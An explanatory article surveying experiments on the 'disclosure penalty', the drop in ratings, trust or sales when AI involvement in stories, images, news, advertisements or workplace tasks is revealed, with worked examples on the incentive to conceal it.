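# Market penalties for disclosing AI use, and the incentive to conceal it

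## What a disclosure penalty is and how it is measured

People often think less of a text, picture, piece of advice or phone call once they learn that an AI system produced it. The disclosure penalty is the drop in price, purchases, trust or ratings caused by revealing AI involvement when the work itself stays the same. Researchers have looked for this penalty in short stories, paintings, advertisements and sales calls, among other things, and do not always find it.

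Where the penalty exists, it gives people a reason to conceal AI use. The person who knows whether AI did the work is usually the seller or author, who loses money or standing by disclosing it. Lawmakers increasingly ask for disclosure anyway. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of how people judge AI art, points out that labelling rules, such as the transparency obligations in the European Union's AI Act, are usually justified as a way to prevent deception. But these rules may also change what people like and buy.

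The disclosure penalty does not measure how good AI work is. The quality effect measures that, as the difference in outcome between AI work and human work when the audience is told nothing about the origin of either. It can be positive even when the disclosure penalty is large. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for a preference for a human judgement or service over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. It is one possible cause of a disclosure penalty, but a buyer without it might still pay less for a product labelled as AI-made, for instance because they infer from the label that it was cheap to make.

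### A worked example

Suppose a company sells 100 units of a human-made greeting card (the numbers are invented). It sells 110 units of an AI-made card with no notice about its origin, and 85 units of the same AI-made card when it is labeled "Made with AI".

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality effect | 110 / 100 − 1 | +10% |
| Disclosure penalty | 85 / 110 − 1 | about −23% |
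| Net effect | 85 / 100 − 1 | −15% |

Customers buy 10% more of the AI card than of the human-made card when the AI card is unlabelled, and labelling it cuts its sales by 22.7%. These percentages multiply rather than add (1.10 × 0.773 = 0.85), so the labelled AI card sells 15% less than the human-made one. Someone who compared only those two cards might conclude that AI makes worse cards, when the gap comes from the label.

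These sales figures give a seller a reason to conceal AI use. The seller sells 110 cards by using AI without disclosing it, 100 by hiring an illustrator, and 85 by using AI openly. Say each card sells for $10 and costs $4 to make with either method. The profits are then $660, $600 and $510, so a seller who must disclose AI use hires the illustrator, while one who can stay silent uses AI. If AI cuts the cost of a card to $2, the seller uses AI under either rule, because even labelled AI cards earn $680, compared with $600 for the illustrator's. Unlabelled AI cards would earn $880, so disclosure still reduces the seller's profit by $200.

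A seller who does not disclose AI use risks an exposure penalty, which is the loss that follows if someone else reveals it. A customer or journalist may find out, or software may detect it. The detection rate is the probability that undisclosed use is revealed.

The figure of 110 also depends on what buyers assume about unlabelled work. At present many seem to assume a human made it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) showed people unlabelled posts, some of which an AI model had rewritten, and later asked who had written them. Readers judged the human posts to be human three times as often as AI (144 judgements against 48), but split evenly on the rewritten ones (275 to 276). The assumption of a human author may not last. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which deals with suspicion in marketplace reviews,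 describes Amazon as a place where buyers can doubt any title because they cannot verify who wrote it. As this doubt spreads, sales of unlabelled work may fall, including human work, and the measured disclosure penalty would shrink even if buyers' attitudes to AI had not improved.

### What people disclose, and how

A shop, newspaper or platform can attach a content label, a visible notice that AI made a text, image, advertisement or product. A person can also admit to using AI in their own work, as a student or consultant might, and the audience then judges the person as well as the work. These two judgements can differ. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted a text's quality equally whether or not it was labelled as made with AI, but thought its creator less qualified and less hard-working if it was.

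In a conversation, identity disclosure means that an AI system tells the person that it is an AI. A much-cited 2019 experiment with a sales chatbot studied this kind of disclosure. Intent disclosure means that the system also tells the person what it is trying to achieve, such as changing their opinion. A caller can know that the voice is artificial without knowing that its operator wants to talk them out of cancelling a subscription.

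The label "made with AI" doesn't distinguish between degrees of AI involvement. Joos and colleagues sort AI involvement in social media posts into four stages: AI helps with ideas before a person writes, AI polishes a person's draft, AI adds its own content to the draft, or AI writes the whole post from a short instruction. The stage disclosed can make a large difference. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) used 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and changed only the statement about AI use, in up to nine versions. The reviewers were six AI models. All six gave lower average ratings to papers described as entirely the work of AI than to papers described as written without it, but there was no significant difference for AI help with writing, coding or research. Studies can also vary the wording and timing of a disclosure. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and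 colleagues, 2026) examines advertisements labelled "human made", "AI assisted" or "AI generated", with the label shown before, during or after the advertisement.

Disclosure may be voluntary or mandatory. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a theoretical paper, models both on a content platform. In the voluntary regime, creators don't have to disclose AI use, and the platform labels whatever its detector flags. In the mandatory regime, creators must label AI content truthfully, and the platform punishes those it catches hiding it, for example by removing the content or cutting off their income. The detector is right with a probability between one half and one for both human and AI content, so it also flags some human work as AI. Whether a market needs mandatory disclosure is disputed, because economic theory describes a process called unravelling, in which everyone discloses voluntarily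 because buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

People can see or hear all of these disclosures. A provenance mark, by contrast, is machine-readable information about how someone made the content. It is stored in signed metadata attached to the file or in a watermark, which is a statistical or hidden signal in AI output that a suitable detector can read but a person cannot. If no software ever turns the mark into a visible notice, it should not reduce the seller's sales, but it does raise the detection rate.

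### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The research began with forecasting formulas, years before chatbots could write well. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people chose between a human forecaster and a statistical model. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done. Beforehand, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own errors, another saw the model's errors, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which was a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came close enough.

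The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model in the task involving students and 90–97% more in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% of whom had seen the model outperform the human. Confidence in the model was also lower among people who had seen it perform. In the first experiment, it averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing the human err reduced confidence in the human much less.

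Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, got what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds; he weighed 164) and let them guess again. Half read that the advice came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the figure was the average of 415 earlier guesses. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

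weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The average was 0.30 for advice from people and 0.45 for advice from an algorithm. This extra weight on the algorithm's advice, called algorithm appreciation, also appeared when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.21 for people, 0.37 for the algorithm) and when they guessed whom a stranger would find attractive (0.26 and 0.38). The 119 researchers who tried to predict the attraction result expected, on average, that participants would give more weight to the human advice.

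The two sets of findings are consistent because Dietvorst and colleagues measured people's choices after they had seen an algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues measured them before. Logg and colleagues note that people in the 2015 experiments who had no performance data either preferred the model or had no preference. They also reran the airline task without feedback, and 88% of participants bet on the algorithm over another participant. Only 66% did so when the alternative was their own estimate, which suggests that some apparent aversion is confidence in one's own judgment. Expertise also affects how people use advice. A group of 70 American national security professionals heavily discounted advice whether it came from an algorithm or a person, which made them less accurate.

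Neither paper is about generative AI, and only the 2019 one tests disclosure in the sense used here. Participants in the 2015 experiments all knew which forecasts came from the model but differed in their experience with it. In the 2019 paper, Logg and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed its stated source. Participants relied on the advice more when it was attributed to an algorithm.

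### Designs that isolate the penalty

The simplest way to look for a disclosure penalty is to show people the same item under different labels. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a short story in the manner of the novelist Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans. Half believed Brown had written it, and half knew ChatGPT had. Since everyone read the same words, any difference between the two groups' responses must come from the label.

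The difference in ratings between work labelled human and work labelled AI can still mislead, because it may include a bonus for the human label as well as a penalty for the AI label. *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey on the value of human effort, cites work by Bellaiche and colleagues as showing that people rate human art up rather than AI art down. Adding a third group that sees no label helps to separate the two effects, but its ratings may not fall between those of the other groups. In *Know Your Author* (2026), the unlabelled stories scored lowest, though not by a reliable margin.

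Changing only the label also leaves the quality effect unmeasured. Joos and colleagues instead omitted the labels and had 214 participants rate human posts and AI-altered posts. The average difference in trustworthiness was 0.016 points on a five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. This result indicates how readers respond when an author polishes a post with AI without disclosing it, but not how they respond when the author does disclose it.

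To measure both quantities, researchers use real AI work and real human work, and compare a blind group with a labelled one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, did this with a small market in computer games, where buyers spent their own bonus money. Buyers who did not know who had designed a game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more. This shows a quality effect in the AI's favour and no detectable disclosure penalty. The buyers had not overlooked the labels, since those asked about them recalled them correctly for 92.8% of games. However, the human designers had all worked with an AI coding agent, and the labels said so in the first of the two buyer experiments. Buyers there were choosing between games made partly by AI and games made entirely by AI, so a dislike of all AI involvement would not have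 shown up.

False labels help researchers separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of the content more precisely. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) explain that changing only the image leaves viewers' beliefs about it uncontrolled, while changing only the label can't show whether the image matters. They therefore showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces, each with no label, a true one or a false one, and recorded their brain activity. These responses were much the same for real and generated faces but varied with the label, and a false label prompted a second evaluation of the face. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg did a similar study with fiction, telling 1,682 readers, truthfully or not, who had written six short stories. Readers preferred the AI's stories, particularly when they wrongly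 believed that a person had written them, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026).

Another way to measure the penalty is to have the same readers rate an author twice. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers rate an author's competence, goodwill and honesty, learn that AI was involved, and rate the author again. This resembles real exposure, where readers find out after they have formed an opinion, but it also makes the study's purpose fairly obvious to them.

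Some experiments with AI labels have found a drop in perceived accuracy or quality, while others have found no significant effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that the use of volunteer samples may partly explain these mixed results. Its own experiment uses a probability sample of British adults.

### Ratings, intentions and purchases

The size of a penalty also depends on whether researchers measure what people say they would pay or what they actually pay. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium*, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* pooled 77 studies and found that people overstate what they would pay by 21% on average, and by more for expensive and specialist goods.

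Abel and Johnson measured all three in the same people. The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest falls in authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. Abel and Johnson had also stopped the story halfway and asked readers how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of dull transcription they would do for it. The label changed these offers by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. These people rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower, but offered about as much money for its ending as for the ending of the human-labelled story.

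Disclosure may reduce payment as well as ratings. The estimates do not rule out a modest effect on payment, up to 0.18 standard deviations, and the sums were tiny. Abel and Johnson also asked for money at the midpoint, when readers already had a reason to want the ending, whereas someone who sees an AI label on a cover decides before reading anything.

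## Experiments that attach an AI label to the same text or image

Abel and Johnson tested a single story, so the fall in its ratings could have depended on that particular story. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), ran the same kind of comparison 16 times with different texts and wordings. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform, between March 2023 and June 2024, and kept 27,491 of them after removing people who failed attention checks. They preregistered every experiment, putting the design and planned analysis on record before collecting data.

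In most of the experiments, each participant read one of a few poems or pieces of prose that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told a random share of participants that an AI had written it and told the rest that a person had. They described that person as a poet in the first experiment and, after that, usually as a participant in an earlier study. Participants then rated the piece for quality, creativity and enjoyment in the early experiments and for general appeal in the later ones.

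The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. According to *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-magazine summary of the research, the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments and averaged 0.24 standard deviations. The effect is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 57% chance that a random reader who thinks a human wrote the text will rate it higher than a random reader who thinks an AI wrote it. The chance would be 50% if the label made no difference.

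ChatGPT wrote nearly all of these texts, so the penalty might have applied only to mediocre writing. For the last experiment, Raj and colleagues therefore used five stories written by people that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Among 1,572 readers, falsely labeling a story as AI-written lowered its appeal by 0.39 points, so the penalty applied to good writing too.

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found the penalty in argumentative essays as well as creative stories. When raters learned that ChatGPT had generated the content, they were less willing to shortlist either kind of text, and they gave lower marks for originality, creativity, emotional authenticity, organisation, and even grammar and vocabulary. The grammar was the same whether or not raters knew about ChatGPT, so the label seems to lower readers'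 whole impression of a text, including features they could check.

### Attempts to reduce the penalty

Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the team had kept looking for conditions under which the penalty would disappear. They first compared different kinds of text. First-person and third-person stories fared about the same, and neither emotional tone nor the choice between poetry and prose made a consistent difference. In one experiment with 2,739 readers, stories about aliens received a smaller penalty than stories about people. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 3,510 readers, that difference disappeared, but stories about animals, which had shown no difference the first time, now had a larger penalty on creativity and quality. With so many combinations to compare, some differences will appear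 by chance.

In an experiment with 3,590 readers, the penalty for the AI label was similar whether they judged texts as art or on objective quality and coherence. In another experiment, with 1,526 people, articles about the emotional or cognitive abilities of AI changed what readers thought AI could do but did not reduce the penalty.

Raj and colleagues then gave the AI author a name, a gender and a picture. This increased the penalty in an experiment with 864 readers, perhaps because they were put off by an AI presented as a person. Two repeats with about 900 readers each found no such effect. The first of these three experiments also let participants give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece, and the AI label had no significant effect on how many did so. This was a weak test because, without the human persona, the label had no clear effect on appeal in that experiment either.

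Experiments that described the text as a collaboration are the most useful for anyone deciding what to disclose. Readers who were told that a person had written a story with an AI model marked it down about as much as readers who thought the AI had written it alone. For the prize-winning stories, the two penalties were 0.390 and 0.393 points. The AI reviewers of conference papers, by contrast, marked down only the papers described as entirely AI's work. But the story readers were not told how much the AI had contributed to the collaboration, and they may have assumed that it did most of the writing.

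### A null result from 254 readers

*Know Your Author* describes a preregistered experiment with much the same design but a different result. Readers saw one of two cheerful summer stories written by the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a human author's name, an AI's name or no author line. The labels made no reliable difference to how creative, enjoyable or original readers found the story, or to their willingness to recommend it.

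| | Raj and colleagues | *Know Your Author* |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 27,491 in 16 experiments | 254 in one experiment |
| Texts | ChatGPT's poems and prose; five prize-winning human stories | Two AI stories of about 200 words |
| Human author | A poet, or a participant in an earlier study | "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" |
| AI author | ChatGPT or "an advanced AI model" | "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing" |
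| Check on readers | Two attention checks | Recall of the label and of the story |
| Average fall in ratings | 6.2% | 4.2%, not statistically significant |

The difference in sample size is enough to explain the conflicting results. In the small experiment, stories with the human label averaged 4.72 out of 7 and stories with the AI label averaged 4.52. That gap is about 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the 0.24 that Raj and colleagues found. With about 80 readers per label, an experiment would detect a true penalty of 0.24 only about a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take around 270 readers per label. The small experiment therefore rules out only a large penalty on stories like these.

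Inattention is a less convincing explanation, because the analysis excluded the 43 of 300 participants who could not correctly recall the author line they had seen just before the story. Excluding them should make a penalty easier to find, though their mistakes suggest that many real readers would miss such a label too. The exclusions may also have distorted the comparison because they were uneven. Of the readers who saw one of the stories under the human name, 27% failed the recall question, compared with 12% elsewhere.

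The wording doesn't explain the clash well either. A professional author should impress readers more than an anonymous survey participant, which would widen the gap between the labels. The flattering description of Claude might have narrowed the gap, although praise for AI's abilities had no such effect in the larger series. Attitudes may also have changed, since the stories date from May 2025, almost a year after the last of the 16 experiments, but Raj and colleagues found no decline in the gap over their 15 months.

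An average penalty near zero can also combine readers who penalize the AI label with readers who don't. In *Know Your Author*, people with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story under the human name, while people with a high opinion of AI showed no such preference, so a sample with more AI enthusiasts would show a smaller penalty. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by readers' familiarity with AI tools, but someone can use these tools every day and still dislike AI fiction.

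### Effort and authenticity

Researchers mainly propose two reasons for the penalty. One is the effort heuristic, a habit of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something, so a story that took seconds to generate seems worse than one that took a week. The other is authenticity. Readers may value a story as the genuine expression of a person's experience, and think that a model has no experience to express. If readers care about effort, someone who spends weeks steering a model towards a good story could escape much of the penalty by explaining how the work was done, but if they care about authenticity, the explanation might not help.

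AI labels change beliefs about effort. Readers in *Know Your Author* estimated that the author had spent an average of 148 minutes on the story when it carried a human name, 75 minutes when it carried no name and 6 minutes when it carried the AI's name. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme guesses. Readers who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.29.

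To test whether such a belief causes the penalty, researchers use mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a label into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here *a* is how much the label changes a belief, such as perceived authenticity, and *b* is the difference in rating associated with a one-unit difference in that belief among people who saw the same label. Their product is the indirect effect, the part of the penalty that seems to come from the change in belief. *The authenticity penalty* reports that in the eight experiments in which Raj and colleagues measured authenticity, the total effect of the AI label was −0.327, of which −0.292 was the indirect effect through authenticity. The remaining direct effect was −0.034, too small to distinguish from zero. On this reading, authenticity accounts for about 89% of the penalty.

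Researchers assign the labels at random, so *a*, the label's effect on perceived authenticity, is causal. The evidence for *b*, the effect of perceived authenticity on appeal, is weaker because researchers don't assign those perceptions. The same reader rates a story's authenticity and its appeal within a minute or two, and someone who dislikes the story may call it inauthentic for that reason. This would produce a large *b* even if authenticity had no influence on appeal. Raters also give lower marks for grammar when they learn of ChatGPT's role, so a general bad impression may be spreading from one rating to the next.

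The effort estimates in *Know Your Author* show how misleading mediation analysis can be. For one of the two stories, the AI label lowered perceived writing time by 2.476 units on a logarithmic scale, and each additional unit was associated with 0.401 more points of enjoyment. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of −0.993, nearly a point on a seven-point scale. Yet readers enjoyed this story slightly more under the AI's name than under the human's. To produce that result, the label would also need a direct effect of +1.106, making the story about a point more enjoyable for some unknown reason. The 0.401 estimate is probably too large because readers assume that a story they enjoy took longer to write. Even among readers who saw the same human name, one story scored higher than the other for both enjoyment and estimated writing time.

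Several beliefs also pass the mediation test, which makes it hard to tell which one explains the penalty. In one experiment by Raj and colleagues, perceived humanness, emotional response, meaningfulness, authenticity and effort could each account for the whole penalty when tested separately. In another, effort explained the penalty best, and controlling for it turned the label's effect positive. The researchers prefer authenticity because it mediated the penalty in every experiment that measured it and still predicted ratings after they controlled for the other candidates. They ruled out a feeling that AI threatens the reader's identity, which did not explain the penalty in either experiment that tested it. But readers who call a text "inauthentic" may mean little more than that a machine wrote it, in which case the mediation result partly restates the label.

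A better test would vary perceived effort directly, for example by giving readers different figures for the hours a person spent on an AI-assisted story. The collaboration labels are the closest test so far. Readers presumably imagine more human work behind a collaboration than behind a text that an AI wrote alone, but the penalty was no smaller, which modestly supports the authenticity explanation.

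### Paintings and portraits

The penalty also applies to images. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites work in which 565 participants rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-made rather than human-made. Part of that gap could come from the human label raising ratings, but one recent result suggests that the AI label lowers them. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), itself an AI-generated article, describes a study in which marking an image as AI-generated lowered its perceived authenticity, while a "human-generated" label had no effect.

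In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated professional-looking headshots, either real photographs or AI-generated pictures of the same people, with or without disclosure of AI use. They judged the AI pictures to be of higher quality than the professional photographs, but disclosure lowered their ratings of the AI pictures' quality. On average, disclosure did not change how attractive or trustworthy the person seemed.

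Here too, the average combined opposite reactions. People who said they knew little about AI rated both the labelled pictures and the people in them lower, while those who said they knew a lot rated both higher. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result fits the split between admirers and critics of AI among the readers of short fiction.

### News articles and photographs

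The penalty for disclosing AI use is inconsistent in news, even though news readers might have more reason to care than fiction readers, because a model can get facts wrong. Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites, summarises a review by Licenji and Hoxha of 47 studies on AI authorship and disclosure in news in *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* Only ten of the studies told readers explicitly that AI was involved and isolated the effect of telling them, and those ten disagreed on whether disclosure reduced trust or credibility.

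Some of the inconsistency may come from the labels, which range from a few words to a paragraph. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short political and lifestyle articles in a laboratory. ChatGPT had either lightly edited each article or written most of it. The articles carried no disclosure, a single line, or a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, confirmed that a human editor had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers rated how fair, unbiased and accurate the articles were, and chose whether to subscribe to the fictional outlet. They could also spend tokens, which they believed were scarce, to see an article's source.

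Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust and subscriptions. Both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often, especially the detailed one. Still, about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version, and many of the others wanted a short line they could expand. An outlet that follows its readers' stated preference could lose subscribers.

With 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small penalty for the one-line disclosure. The short and long disclosures also described AI's role differently. For a lightly edited article, the short version mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the long version listed structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the apparently greater AI involvement, or to the suggestion that AI had a role in checking facts, rather than to the length of the notice.

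In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger preregistered test, with pictures instead of text. They showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a news site where academics write. The article appeared with either the original agency photograph or a close copy made with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, with or without a line stating the picture's source. Participants then chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

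| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Labelling the AI image left demand for the newsletter almost unchanged, at 37.2% compared with 37.0%. The experiment was large enough to rule out average effects of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but not smaller ones. A label can do little when people don't take it in, and nearly half of those who saw the AI image with a caption identifying it as AI-generated said afterwards that it was not AI-generated, even though readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average.

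People's beliefs about the picture were associated with a much larger difference in demand. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, whether or not they were right. If that belief caused the whole 10-point drop, the label should have lowered demand by only about 0.6 points, because it raised the share of people who held the belief by 5.8 points. An effect that small is far below what the experiment could detect, so the absence of an average effect is compatible with a substantial penalty among people who notice the label.

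It is less clear that the belief causes the loss of demand. Adena and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random, and they asked about the picture after people had made their choice about the newsletter. Someone who already distrusted the site might have been more likely both to refuse the newsletter and to call the photograph fake. The researchers therefore isolated the part of the belief produced by the random labelling. With this method, they linked the belief to lower ratings of the site's quality, but their estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to be useful. The method also assumes that the label affects readers only through their beliefs about the picture, but one participant took the caption to mean that AI had written the whole article.

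### Suspicion and unlabelled work

More than two-fifths of the people who saw the real protest photograph thought it was AI-generated, whether or not it carried the agency's credit. Such suspicion can penalize work made without AI. Pipeline Mag reports similar behaviour in an August 2026 Nielsen Norman Group study that compared AI images with real stock photographs at the top of web pages. Viewers trusted the companies behind the pages equally until they suspected that an image was AI-generated. They then trusted the company less, even if the image was a real photograph. One participant, asked only about trust in the company, dismissed a photograph of real people as fake. As in the newsletter experiment, the viewers who became suspicious may have been more distrustful to begin with.

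People now struggle to tell which images are AI-generated. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults correctly identified about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025, close to the 50% they would get by guessing. If viewers penalize images that look artificial to them, they now penalize photographers almost as often as people who use AI.

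AI labels could help photographers by giving viewers a reason to trust images without a label. But viewers might then also trust unlabelled AI images, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for this effect in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. Each person saw 12 imitation Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six contained real news photographs and six contained AI-made or AI-altered images, including one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. For two-thirds of the participants, three of the six AI images carried a label, which read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then judged whether each event had happened.

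Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations. Viewers seem to have treated either wording as a general warning. This drop differs from the penalties on stories and paintings because viewers were judging whether the event took place, so the label was relevant evidence and a lower rating was often more accurate.

The labels also raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019 on the same scale, about a fifth of the direct effect. In a set of 12 posts with three labels, the labels removed roughly 0.27 points of belief from the labelled posts (3 × 0.091) and added about 0.17 points across the other nine (9 × 0.019). Most of the gain may have gone to real photographs. Belief rose by 0.024 for those and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, but the smaller rise is not distinguishable from zero, and the experiment was too small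 to establish whether the two differ. If the smaller rise is real, someone who posts an unlabelled AI image among labelled ones avoids the penalty and gains a little credibility from other people's disclosures.

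## Experiments on people who admit using AI

People can think less of someone for using AI without thinking less of the work, as Rae's experiment with labelled text showed. In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire reports the same pattern from three experiments and a field survey. People judged creative work that a human made with an AI no differently from work by two humans, but they thought less of the creators who had used AI and assumed they had put in less effort.

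### Thirteen experiments on trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether disclosing AI use lowers trust in the person or firm that discloses it. The more than 5,000 participants included students, legal analysts and hiring managers. According to the researchers' EGADE article, *I Use AI at Work*, the tasks ranged from routine emails and job application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements.

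Trust fell in every experiment, and Ober (2025) gives three of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These figures don't show that designers lose more trust than professors, because the percentage depends on how the rating scale is numbered. A drop from 5 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 20%, but if the same scale is numbered from 0 to 6, the drop is from 4 to 3, which is 25%.

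The grading experiment also included a teacher who had handed the work to a human assistant. Glessmer (2025), a teacher who blogged about the paper, notes that students trusted this teacher more than the one who used AI. Both teachers had avoided the grading, so a belief that the teacher made less effort can't fully explain the loss of trust. Distrust of algorithms doesn't fully explain it either, because people trusted someone who used AI less than they trusted an AI that did the same task alone.

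Schilke and Reimann propose that disclosure reduces legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is acceptable in its setting. People expect a human to do the writing and thinking in a job, so someone who admits using AI appears to have broken that norm. Three of the 13 experiments tested this explanation, and in each, lower perceived legitimacy accounted for the loss of trust.

The same researchers tried to break legitimacy into parts in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, while others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a fall of about 15%, or 0.46 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true fall could plausibly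 be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.82 points. Using ChatGPT to dismiss someone may seem especially callous, so the result may not apply to using it to draft a budget or a timetable.

Participants who saw the disclosure also rated the director's conduct as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. When the researchers tested each rating separately, mediation analysis attributed 0.37 points of lost trust to typicality, 0.52 to authenticity and 0.63 to commitment, but trust fell by only 0.43 points in total. A general impression of the director has probably inflated these figures, as with the estimates of writing time in *Know Your Author*. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their experiment doesn't establish the order of these beliefs or whether one causes another.

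### Softer wording, mandatory disclosure and exposure

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread their work, or that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Observers may suspect that people who admit to a little AI use are understating it. Trust also fell when observers already knew that AI was involved, which suggests that mentioning it causes part of the loss. Glessmer explains that a statement meant to reassure people can draw attention to a practice and make them wonder whether it is appropriate.

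In the experiments, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, although following a rule might seem less damaging than volunteering a confession. A disclosure rule therefore puts people who obey it at a disadvantage to those who break it without being caught, so the researchers' 2026 paper recommends strong enforcement wherever disclosure is mandatory.

Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector, so concealing it is risky. Suppose, using invented numbers, that trust in a designer falls by 20 points if they admit using AI, by 30 if they are exposed, and not at all if they conceal it successfully. On average, concealment then loses them less trust than disclosure unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. If exposure lowers trust by 60 points, the threshold falls to one in three.

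*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) suggests that being upfront may be the better policy. The size of the penalty for being exposed isn't enough to show this, since someone who is very unlikely to be caught may still do better by staying silent. The advice is more convincing for people who would have to conceal AI use repeatedly. If each project carries an independent 5% risk of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure over 20 projects is 64%, and a single exposure could cast doubt on all the earlier work.

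People are also slightly more willing to use AI when they can hide it. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people playing economic games could hand their decisions to an AI model. They did so 41% of the time when the other player could not tell, and 38% when the other player could.

### Colleagues and job candidates

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied how people judge colleagues and job candidates who use AI. Dolan (2025) describes their four preregistered experiments in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell others which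 tool they had used.

The second experiment suggests that this fear is justified. The researchers asked 1,215 people to rate employees from short descriptions that mentioned help from AI, help from another source or no help. Participants rated the employees helped by AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than those who had other help or none. The 384 versions of the description varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, but none of these changed the penalty.

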